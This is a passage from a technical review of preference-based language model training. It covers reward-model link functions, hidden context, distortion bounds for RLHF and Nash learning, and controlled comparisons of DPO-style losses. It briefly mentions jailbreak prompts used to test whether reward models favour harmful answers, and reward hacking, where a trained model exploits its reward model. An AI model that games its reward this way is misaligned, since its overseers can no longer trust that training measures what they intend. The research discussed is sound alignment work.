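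Under mild conditions, the fit still ranks answers by average utility if the hidden context acts like noise that is independent and identically distributed across answers. The Pell Grant case doesn't meet this condition, because the hidden context affects one answer far more than the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average-utility ranking from comparisons alone.

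Like the ordinal reward model described earlier, their proposed method gives each answer a distribution of scores. A wide distribution suggests that something unseen affects the labels. They tested this on an Anthropic dataset in which some labellers chose the more helpful answer and others chose the less harmful one. The researchers also collected jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and measured how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one:

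| Reward model | Labels used | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The method detected the mixture. The answers explained 0.63 and 0.53 of the variation in scores for the separate sets of labels, and 0.41 for the combined set. But the drop in harmful preferences came from ranking answers by the 1st percentile of their score distributions. With average scores, the distributional model did worse than the ordinary one.

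Ranking by a low percentile comes close to giving a veto to whichever context rates an answer worst. This is sensible when the contexts are helpfulness and harmlessness and the prompt is a jailbreak. It would be harder to defend if the lowest scores came from a few labellers who object to any mention of contraception.

### When the hidden context is what happened

This problem can arise even when people don't disagree over values. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict what happens when a robot arm pushes a cube past an obstacle. The model gave a probability to each of 12 outcomes, such as reaching the target or falling off the table. They then continued training it on comparisons from a truthful judge, who saw the real outcome (the hidden context)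 and said which of two described outcomes was closer to it.

As a simplified case, suppose the cube ends up on the left half of the time and on the right the other half. The correct side is always the most accurate description, followed by "middle" and then the wrong side. Over many trials, each of the three descriptions therefore wins half of its comparisons with each of the others. A Bradley-Terry fit then gives each one a probability of one third, even though the cube never ends up in the middle.

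In the experiment, training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occurred under the given conditions. Shi and colleagues had calculated beforehand that the loss's optimum would put 37.9 points there, so the shift came from the loss, not from a failure of training. Adding more comparisons didn't remove the shift. With the same comparisons, a loss that modelled how the judge chose left at most 1.4 points on such outcomes.

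The damage to decisions was smaller. With a fixed safety threshold, the robot wrongly rejected about 13% of pushes, up from 1.7%. Resetting the threshold removed the loss in utility, but this requires the true probabilities that comparisons were supposed to replace. Excluding physically impossible outcomes left about 29 points of misplaced probability but reduced the average utility loss to below one percentage point.

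The experiment used one small model on one simulated task, without the reference model or other values of $\beta$ that developers would use with DPO. But it is unusually clear evidence that Bradley-Terry training can make a correct model wrong. In most chatbot training, nobody interprets the scores as probabilities of events, so this harm wouldn't arise.

### Distortion and Nash learning

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) use distortion, a concept from voting theory, to measure how much average utility pooling can lose. A method's distortion is the largest ratio, across all possible populations, of the highest average utility that any allowed model could achieve to the average utility of the model the method selects. A distortion of 2 means that the selected model always achieves at least half of the highest possible average utility.

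They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that a person picks $y$ over $z$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa[u(y)-u(z)])$, where $\kappa$ is choice sharpness (their paper calls it $\beta$). On this scale, the opening example has a sharpness of 4 and utility gaps of 0.375 and 1. If everyone gives their less preferred answer a utility of 0, A's average utility is 0.25 and B's is 0.33. RLHF with no penalty picks A, so the ratio of the best average utility to the chosen answer's is 1.33.

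Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a model whose answers win at least half of the votes, on average, against those of any other allowed model, without fitting a reward. Game theory guarantees that such a model exists, though it may have to mix several answers. This matters when majority preferences form a cycle, because then no single answer beats all the others.

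The proof of its guarantee is short. Because utilities lie between 0 and 1, straight lines can bound the sigmoid over the relevant range. If $U$ is average utility, then for any two answers

$$p(y \succ z) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \tfrac{\kappa}{4}\,U(y) - \big(\sigma(\kappa)-\tfrac12\big)\,U(z)$$

Now let $y$ come from the Nash model and $z$ from the model with the highest average utility. The Nash model wins at least half of the votes, so the left side is at least zero on average. Rearranging gives

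$$\frac{U(\text{best})}{U(\text{Nash})} \;\le\; \frac{\kappa/4}{\sigma(\kappa)-\tfrac12}$$

The right side compares the sigmoid's slope at zero with its average slope up to $\kappa$, so it measures how far the link is from linear. For RLHF without a limit on departure from the reference model, the proof uses the same step twice, which squares the bound:

| Chance of picking one's worst answer over one's best | Choice sharpness | Guarantee for Nash learning | Guarantee for RLHF, no limit on departure |
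| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 27% | 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 0.01% | 9.2 | 4.6 | 21 |

The RLHF column lists an upper bound, so it may overstate the distortion. For large $\kappa$, Gölz and colleagues prove only that the true distortion lies between about $\kappa$ and this bound. In their model, DPO has the same distortion as RLHF.

The guarantees get worse as people choose more reliably, because votes without mistakes don't show how strongly people prefer one option to another, as in the earlier proof with two prompts.

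If each person gives only one comparison, no method can improve on the guarantee for Nash learning. For example, suppose sharpness is 4.6 and there are many possible answers. About 19% of people give one special answer a utility of 1 and all the others 0, while the remaining 81% give the special answer 0 and all the others 0.1. Every pair of answers then splits the vote evenly. The special answer has an average utility of 0.19, compared with 0.08 for the others, but nothing in the data distinguishes it from them.

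RLHF does much worse when the trained model has to stay close to a reference model. If most comparisons in a dataset involve an answer C that the reference model almost never writes, the fitted rewards of A and B depend mainly on how each does against C. But the trained model can't stray far enough from the reference model to use C, so its performance depends on choosing between A and B, a comparison that had little influence on the fit. In cases like this, RLHF's distortion grows exponentially with sharpness. If developers choose which answers to pair instead of drawing them independently, the distortion has no upper limit. Nash learning has the same guarantee in all these cases.

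These worst cases depend on a mismatch between the answers in the dataset and those the reference model gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how well RLHF performs when the two match. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues focus on this mismatch in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a follow-up that shares an author with the original paper. They analyse RLHF with limits on the size of the rewards and defend it as "a decent utilitarian aligner".

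A better worst-case guarantee also doesn't mean a better result every time. In the opening example, A wins 55% of the votes, so Nash learning without a penalty always gives A, just as RLHF does.

### What richer labels can recover

Since anonymous votes aren't enough, Shirali and colleagues ask what a developer could do with some information about who gave them. DPO in effect treats the average of people's choice probabilities as the sigmoid of their average gap $\bar\Delta$. A better approximation includes the variance of the gap between people:

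$$P(A \text{ over } B) \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta)$$

In the opening example, $\bar\Delta$ is −0.33 and the variance is 6.7. The first term alone predicts that A will get 42% of the votes. Adding the second term raises the prediction to 55%, which is almost exactly the true share. The match is partly luck, because the approximation is less reliable when people differ this much. A developer who knew the variance could therefore see that B might have the higher average utility even though A got 55% of the votes.

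Developers can estimate the variance from pairs of labels by the same person, but not from anonymous labels. If a person's choice on one comparison helps to predict their choice on another, people differ in stable ways. Many labelling companies presumably know which worker gave each label, so developers could often get this information cheaply.

With a label from every type of person on every pair, a developer can recover average utility exactly, by keeping only the unanimous cases. Take three labellers, two who prefer A by 1.5 and one who prefers B by 4. If they choose independently, the odds that a unanimous vote is for A multiply together:

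$$e^{1.5}\times e^{1.5}\times e^{-4} = e^{-1}$$

Dividing the log-odds of −1 by the number of labellers, three, gives the correct average gap of −0.33. But all three agree only 4.5% of the time, and the method discards all other comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types of people, any loss of this direct kind that recovers average utility must ignore every case of disagreement.

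The method also depends heavily on the sigmoid. It estimates how much the third labeller cares from the 2% of cases in which they pick A, so the estimate is wrong if those are misclicks unrelated to utility. It therefore relies on the part of the curve where the choice of link function matters most and is hardest to check.

Shirali and colleagues tried the method on Llama-3-8B with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The share of test pairs ranked in line with average utility rose from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO and from 89.6% to 93.9% for a separate reward model. But they redrew each set of votes until all three users agreed, and the comparison doesn't count the labels they discarded. They suggest it may be more practical to fit a reward model for each type of user, average the rewards, and train on the result.

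### Whether average utility is the right standard

Most of these criticisms assume that a model should maximise average utility. Aouad and colleagues support this assumption with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Roughly, suppose that individuals and society both rank gambles by expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Then social utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and equal weights are meaningful only if a unit of utility is the same for everyone.

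Choice data don't provide such a unit. When the smaller group in the opening example picks B 98% of the time, the sigmoid converts this to a gap of 4. But these people might just read more carefully. If their choices are three times as sharp as everyone else's, their gap in common units is 1.33, and the average gap becomes 0.56 in favour of A. The votes are the same in both cases, so whether the Bradley-Terry fit picked the wrong answer depends on the relative strength of the two groups' preferences, which nobody has measured.

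Borda requires no such comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if everyone votes for the answer they prefer, an answer's Borda score is its average percentile in people's own rankings. Someone who expresses every opinion forcefully has no more influence than someone who is reserved. They also note that it "could be quite dangerous" to cater to the people with the most extreme preferences. Maximizing average utility does that if the extremes are large enough. Borda limits their effect, but the same limit harms the students who need the Pell Grant.

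Averaging can also conflict with standards of fairness. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half of people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but many people would consider the first answer fairer, and a rule that multiplies utilities instead of adding them would choose it. Applying such a rule requires more than one comparison from each person, but two can be enough if the model of their choices is right.

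Shirali and colleagues argue that a weighted average is the only rule that comparisons can support, because comparisons reveal differences in a person's utility between options but not its level, so they can't show who is worst off. This is a good argument about what the data can determine, but it doesn't show that averaging is fair. They agree that the choice of rule is "inherently a social and policy question", and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

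Here, as with the labellers divided over brevity, a developer can sometimes avoid the choice by having the model ask the user. The college chatbot could ask about family income before deciding whether to mention the Pell Grant. That doesn't work when everyone has to receive the same answer, or when people would rather not say.

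## When the shape of the loss changes the trained model

Two reward models can rank every answer identically and still lead to different chatbots. This can happen when the developer's method uses the differences between scores, but not when it uses only the order of the answers.

### Order and distance

In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the top one. If the developer doubles every score, cubes it or replaces it with its rank, the same answer comes out on top. A link that distorts the gaps does no harm here as long as it keeps the order. Other common uses fall on both sides:

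| Use of the score | What it depends on |
| --- | --- |
| Showing the best of $n$ answers to a prompt | Order within the prompt |
| Picking the best and worst answers as a pair for DPO | Order within the prompt |
| GRPO with groups of two | Order within the pair |
| Discarding all answers below a fixed score | Order across prompts |
| Training with a penalty for leaving the reference model | Size of the gaps |
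| Adding up several rewards, or reporting an average | Size of the gaps |

Training without a penalty is a borderline case. The optimum is then to give the top-scoring answer every time (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*), so the gaps between scores matter only because a real model falls short of that optimum.

With the penalty, the best model multiplies each answer's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so differences between gaps grow exponentially. Take the three links compared earlier, with the gap for a 75% preference set to 1 on each. The middle columns show how much training multiplies the odds of the preferred answer when $\beta$ is 1. The last column shows what happens to the 75% preference if the developer then retunes $\beta$ so that all three links treat a 99% preference alike:

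| Link | 75% preference | 99% preference | 75% preference after retuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sigmoid | 2.7 | 66 | 2.7 |
| Probit | 2.7 | 31 | 3.4 |
| Linear | 2.7 | 7 | 8.4 |

Tuning $\beta$ can make the links agree at one point but not at two.

Best-of-n doesn't fully escape the problem. Transforming a finished score is harmless, but fitting a new reward model with a different loss may not be. If the network can't fit every pair, the loss influences which pairs it ranks wrongly, and best-of-n then picks different answers. Sampling the same number of answers for every prompt also uses as much computation on a spelling question as on a question about doses. A developer who wanted to use more on the questions that matter more would again need the gaps between scores.

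### The case for order alone

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that developers require more of the Bradley-Terry model than they need to find good answers. A reward model only has to put answers in the right order, they say, so any increasing transformation of the true reward will do. They assume that labellers are more likely to pick the better answer when the true gap in reward is larger, but they don't assume that this probability follows a particular curve.

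Their alternative is an ordinary classifier. They split each comparison into two examples, one answer labelled "won" and the other "lost", and train the classifier to predict the label from the prompt and a single answer. They use the log-odds of winning as the score. This allows off-the-shelf methods such as decision trees, which don't fit easily into the paired structure of a Bradley-Terry model.

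They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs with six language models and two Anthropic datasets. A separate reward model supplied the labels, with sigmoid noise that made between 5% and 38% of them wrong. The Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, and the classifiers did better above that. Real data may well have more than 10% wrong labels, since the InstructGPT labellers' agreement rate is consistent with an error rate of about 16%.

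All of these runs used best-of-500 sampling, so their results depended only on how the answers were ranked. The classifier's score estimates the log-odds of beating a random opponent, which is the log-odds of the Borda score. With unlimited data it therefore ranks answers just as a Bradley-Terry fit does, but it spaces them differently. If three answers had true rewards of 0, 1 and 4, and comparisons drew them equally often, the classifier would score them −1.03, −0.30 and 1.46. The upper gap is three times the lower one in the true rewards, but only 2.4 times in the classifier's scores. This makes no difference to best-of-500 sampling but does change the result of penalised training. Sun and colleagues limit their claim to uses such as sampling, where it holds, and extending it to RLHF in general would be a mistake.

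Their theory also supports the earlier point that reward gaps are least stable when preferences are nearly unanimous. An error in the estimated choice rate produces an error in the reward gap that is about 4 times as large when the choice rate is 50% and 101 times as large when it is 99%, so they advise comparing answers that are fairly close in quality.

### Whether a loss needs a theory of choice

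A more ambitious defence of the standard losses comes from Zhou and colleagues, who argue that a developer can forget about models of human choice altogether. Write the loss on one record as $\psi(-\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the gap from the chosen answer to the rejected one and $\psi$ is strictly increasing. For DPO, $\psi(z) = \log(1+e^z)$. Their main theorem is that any such $\psi$ is compatible with any choice model in a broad class. The class and the training objective rest on four assumptions:

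- **Proper losses.** The penalty for leaving the reference model has to come from a proper loss. The reason is that developers train in rounds, and the best model from one round should be the best starting point for the next, whatever the new rewards are. The penalty is then a Bregman divergence, such as KL.
- **Lotteries.** A labeller can face a random mixture of two answers, and chooses it at the average of the two rates. If A beats C 60% of the time and B beats C 80%, a coin flip between A and B beats C 70% of the time. Older theories needed a continuum of options, and mixtures take their place.
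- **Monotonicity.** If A beats B at least as reliably as D beats E, and B beats C at least as reliably as E beats F, then A beats C at least as reliably as D beats F.
- **Limited abstention.** Labellers may decline to choose, but not between two copies of the same answer. If nobody abstains when comparing either of two answers with a third, and both are better than the third or both are worse, then nobody abstains between those two. Any preference must also be reachable through a chain of comparisons on which nobody abstains.

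Under the assumptions about choice, the probability of choosing $y$ over $y'$ is $F(u(y)-u(y'))$ for some utility $u$ and some increasing function $F$. The probabilities of choosing $y$ over $y'$ and $y'$ over $y$ can add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability of abstaining.

These assumptions are weaker than Bradley-Terry, but they exclude some familiar behaviour. Monotonicity rules out majority cycles. It also means that, on a given prompt, a 75% preference for a concise answer and a 75% preference for an accurate one reflect equal gaps, even if labellers spot rambling much more easily than errors. The abstention rule excludes the torn labellers described earlier. Everyone may readily prefer both an accurate answer and a kind answer to one that is rude and wrong, yet some may still decline to choose between the accurate answer and the kind one.

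Lotteries and monotonicity also fit together less easily than they seem. Suppose choices follow the sigmoid and A leads B by 4, so A wins 98.2% of the time. A coin flip between A and B then beats B 74% of the time and loses to A 74% of the time. Suppose three other answers each lead the next by 1.5, so each beats the next 82% of the time. Because 82% exceeds 74%, monotonicity requires the top answer to beat the bottom one at least 98.2% of the time, but the sigmoid gives 95.3%. A linear link avoids this conflict, because averaging choice rates is then the same as averaging utilities. Zhou and colleagues require monotonicity for only one mixing probability, which need not be one half, so the example isn't a refutation. But it suggests that the assumptions favour some links more than the paper implies.

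### Where the value judgment goes

The proof of the main theorem is constructive. Let $q$ be the probability that the choice model gives to the answer that lost. Define the loss in terms of $q$ as $\ell_0(q) = \psi(F^{-1}(q))$, which is increasing. Then construct a partner $\ell_1$, the loss for the case in which that answer wins, with slope

$$\ell_1'(q) = -\frac{1-q}{q}\,\ell_0'(q)$$

If the answer's true chance of winning is $q^*$, the slope of the expected loss is $\ell_0'(q)\,(q-q^*)/q$, which is zero only when $q = q^*$, so the pair of losses is strictly proper. This construction works for every $F$, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that the human choice model "vanishes".

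However, training doesn't use the partner loss. It applies $\psi$ to whichever answer won, so if a share $p$ of labellers pick A, the average loss is $p\,\psi(-\Delta) + (1-p)\,\psi(\Delta)$, with $\Delta$ now the gap from A to B. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\psi'(\Delta)}{\psi'(-\Delta)}$$

$F$ doesn't appear in this equation. Once the developer has chosen $\psi$, the ratio of its slopes determines how a choice frequency becomes a gap. For DPO's loss the right side is $e^{\Delta}$, so a 90-10 split becomes a gap of 2.20 whatever the developer assumes about how labellers choose. If the developer pairs this loss with a probit choice model, as the theorem permits, that model predicts that 98.6% of labellers will pick A, although only 90% did.

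The reply is right that using the logistic loss doesn't commit a developer to Gumbel noise or to Luce's axiom. But the gradient of the loss still sets the rate at which one person's satisfaction trades against another's, even if the developer rejects the choice model as a description of how people choose.

The same framework covers many popular modifications, which makes it less useful for choosing among them. It permits SimPO's margin if the margin is taken to mean that labellers can abstain. A margin of 1.10 then implies that half of labellers would decline to choose between equally good answers, even if the form used to collect the data required a choice. The framework also permits dividing by length, because the geometric mean is the single probability closest to all the token probabilities under one divergence, and adding a fixed amount per token, which follows from another divergence.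 It does exclude losses that rise again when the gap is too wide, such as IPO's. Zhou and colleagues also prove that, with more than two answers, if each answer's term in a proper loss depends only on that answer's probability, the term must be a logarithm. This is a better reason for the KL penalty than ease of computation, though it concerns consistent forecasting and not what people should get.

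Their small experiment shows how much freedom the theory leaves in choosing a loss. They trained Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, for 200 steps with the exponential loss $e^{-\Delta}$ and with three non-convex losses that level off when the model has a pair badly wrong. The non-convex losses won 44.6%, 54.5% and 53.0% of comparisons with the exponential one, averaged over two runs. At a gap of $\Delta = -5$, the slope of the exponential loss has magnitude 148, and that of the third non-convex loss 0.015. One dissenting label can therefore dominate an update with the exponential loss but has almost no effect with the other. Since the theory allows both losses, it can't justify the choice of either.

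A developer can also separate description from valuation by fitting the reward model with whichever link predicts choices best and then applying a chosen curve to the scores. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) does something close to this. Its method, PAR, subtracts a reference answer's score from each new answer's score and passes the difference through a sigmoid. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the result is the probability that the new answer beats the reference, so each percentage point adds the same reward, whereas the raw score rewards equal gains in log-odds. The paper compares PAR with the raw score on four base models and recommends it as protection against the trained model exploiting the reward model. In its ablations, PAR still performed well over a second pass through the data. The motive is again practical, but here the curve is a separate step that a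 developer can see and change.

### Eight losses with equal tuning

If the shape of the loss matters in theory, it should show up when researchers change the loss and hold everything else fixed. Most papers that introduce a loss compare a carefully tuned new method with older ones run at their default settings. Gorbatovski and colleagues gave eight losses the same fine-tuned starting models and tried at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each. The table shows the best result for each loss on an easy task (summarising Reddit posts with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model) and on a harder one (Arena-Hard questions with an 8-billion-parameter model):

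| Loss | Type | Summaries, win rate | Arena-Hard, win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2% | 19.0% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4% | 19.1% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6% | 21.5% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2% | 20.9% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6% | 17.3% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8% | 15.1% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4% | 15.2% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2% | 13.5% |

The four pairwise losses are hard to distinguish on Arena-Hard, where the margins of error are about two points either way. DPO and IPO score almost the same, even though their loss curves differ. Zhao and colleagues also tuned the logistic and squared losses separately, and found that the logistic loss did better on AlpacaEval 2. ORPO's odds ratio did as well as DPO's probability ratio once ORPO was given a separate fine-tuning stage and a tuned $\beta$.

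Whether the loss compares the two answers did make a difference. A pairwise loss depends only on the gap between their scores, while a pointwise loss separately pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight losses into two groups of four, separating pairwise from pointwise gave the largest difference on every measure for the 8-billion-parameter model. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model showed the same pattern, but the 3-billion-parameter model did not show it clearly on either the easy summaries or the harder questions.

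Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity. Suppose both answers to a prompt score 2. ASFT, the simplest of the pointwise losses, pushes the chosen answer's score up with a gradient of 0.12 and the rejected answer's down with a gradient of 0.88, so most of the update goes toward lowering the prompt's average score. A pairwise loss pushes both equally and leaves the average unchanged. The model has capacity to spare on easy tasks and can't do much with either kind of loss on very hard ones, so the difference appears on tasks of intermediate difficulty.

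A pointwise loss also involves a normative assumption. It needs a zero point for rewards, which comparisons don't determine. It treats the winner of a comparison as good and the loser as bad, even if both answers were excellent. This is the clearest case in the controlled evidence of an unsupported assumption accompanying a worse model.

### Twenty variants of DPO

Li (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with 20 versions of DPO, five times each, on school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. None beat the original by a statistically significant amount. Li puts the effect of the loss at about one percentage point, compared with about 50 for model size.

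The figures don't support such a small number. The averages ran from 38.2% for SimPO to 53.9% for ORPO, with DPO at 49.8%. ORPO's 4.1-point lead over DPO failed the test only because Li, reasonably, set a strict threshold to allow for 19 comparisons. By a rough calculation from the spread between DPO runs, a variant would need a true lead of seven or eight points to pass that threshold four times out of five. The experiment shows that no variant was dramatically better, but not that the loss hardly matters.

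Li also trained several methods at different model sizes. These are the shares of GSM8K problems solved:

| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 19.6% | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| Imitating correct solutions | 34.0% | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | 81.4% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 85.8% |

Between 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, SimPO went from worst to best, and IPO went from leading DPO by three points to trailing it by more than two. (The table omits a 3-billion-parameter model that mostly failed to put its answers in the required format.) Formatting seems to explain part of the reversal. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO's answers followed the format unusually well, while the model trained by imitation lost 3.9 points on correct answers with formatting errors.

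Li's settings may also explain part of the small-model result. Li didn't tune each method, and ran SimPO with $\beta$ at 0.1 and a margin of 0.5. Those settings require the chosen response's length-averaged probability to be 148 times the rejected one's. At the $\beta$ of 2.5 that Meng and colleagues recommend, 1.2 times is enough for the same margin. The settings can't be the whole explanation, since SimPO did best with them at 7 billion parameters, but they make the small-model result a poor guide to SimPO.

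The differences were also much smaller outside the training task. At 1.5 billion parameters, five methods that were 19 points apart on GSM8K were within 0.6 points of one another on harder mathematics problems, and six trained models were within 0.5 points on tests of general reasoning. Because mathematics problems have correct answers, the experiment can't show whether the loss matters when labellers disagree or when a model must trade one user's tastes against another's.

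### The loss against everything else

Tuning often matters more than the choice of loss, so a developer who switches losses without retuning is mostly measuring the effect of tuning. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments, adding an adjustable $\beta$ to ASFT raised its win rate by 43 points on summaries and 8 points on AlpacaEval 2. The same change raised ORPO's win rate by 7 and 3.5 points, respectively. Moving ORPO's fine-tuning into a separate stage raised its length-controlled win rate from 14.8% to 24.1%.

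Model size matters even more, though comparisons by size partly measure how good each model was before preference training. In Li's table, going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters adds 56 points before any preference training. On Arena-Hard, Gorbatovski and colleagues' best result rose from 6.8% with the 3-billion-parameter Llama to 21.5% with the 8-billion-parameter one. With the larger model, fine-tuning alone reached 2.6%. The worst preference loss added 11 points to that, the best loss scored 8 points higher than the worst, and the pairwise losses differed from one another by at most 2.5 points.

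Data has diminishing returns. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) finds that the gain from preference training grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where $M$ is the amount of preference data and $K$ is the optimisation effort. If optimisation isn't the bottleneck, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises this quantity by only 12%. The same form fitted best-of-n and a method that reweights answers by their scores, so the returns diminish whether or not the gaps matter. The fits used simulated preferences, and the paper leaves human preferences and full training for later work.

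Which comparisons a developer collects may matter more than how many. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) finds that how useful a pair is depends on the model being trained, so a filter that improves one model can harm another. Its selection method works with several losses, which suggests that developers can choose the data and the loss fairly independently.

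A developer who wants good average quality should probably pick a pairwise loss, tune it, and spend the remaining effort elsewhere. The published comparisons report almost nothing about how the gains are spread across prompts or people, so developers have to check that themselves.

### Checks a developer can run

Refitting the reward model with another link tests whether the choice of link matters for a dataset. The second model is trained on the same data with $-\log\Phi(\Delta)$ in place of $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, and each version is trained with several random seeds. Each version then weights the same sample of perhaps 64 answers per prompt from the reference model by $\exp(r/\beta)$, with $\beta$ chosen so that both versions depart from the reference model by the same amount. This approximates the result of penalised training without training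 a language model. The link matters if changing it shifts the weights more than changing the seed does. If the two versions agree on the top answer of each 64 but not on the weights, the problem lies in the sizes of the reward gaps, and best-of-n would avoid it.

One way to test whether a reward model's gaps reflect importance is to have people grade a few hundred pairs of answers by how much the difference matters. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) gives its automatic judge a five-step scale, from one answer being significantly better, through a tie, to the other being significantly better, and people could use the same scale. They would rate their certainty separately, because otherwise the grades may measure how easy the difference is to see. If the gaps reflect importance, larger gaps should go with higher grades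 among pairs on which nearly everyone agrees. Those pairs should include some spelling corrections and some dose corrections. If both kinds have similar gaps and very different grades, the reward model has learned how easy a difference is to see instead of how much it matters.

In DPO, each record's gradient is scaled by $\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)$, which the training software already computes. Developers can add up these weights by topic, and by labeller if the records allow it. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 comparisons about spelling with an average $\sigma(-\Delta)$ of 0.1, and 100 about doses with an average of 0.4. Doses make up 9% of the records but receive 29% of the weight. For GRPO, developers can add up the absolute advantages instead. These totals leave out differences in length and in how strongly each text affects the model's parameters, so recording the size of each gradient would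 be more accurate. Developers should write down the shares they want before they look at the totals, since almost any split can seem reasonable afterwards.
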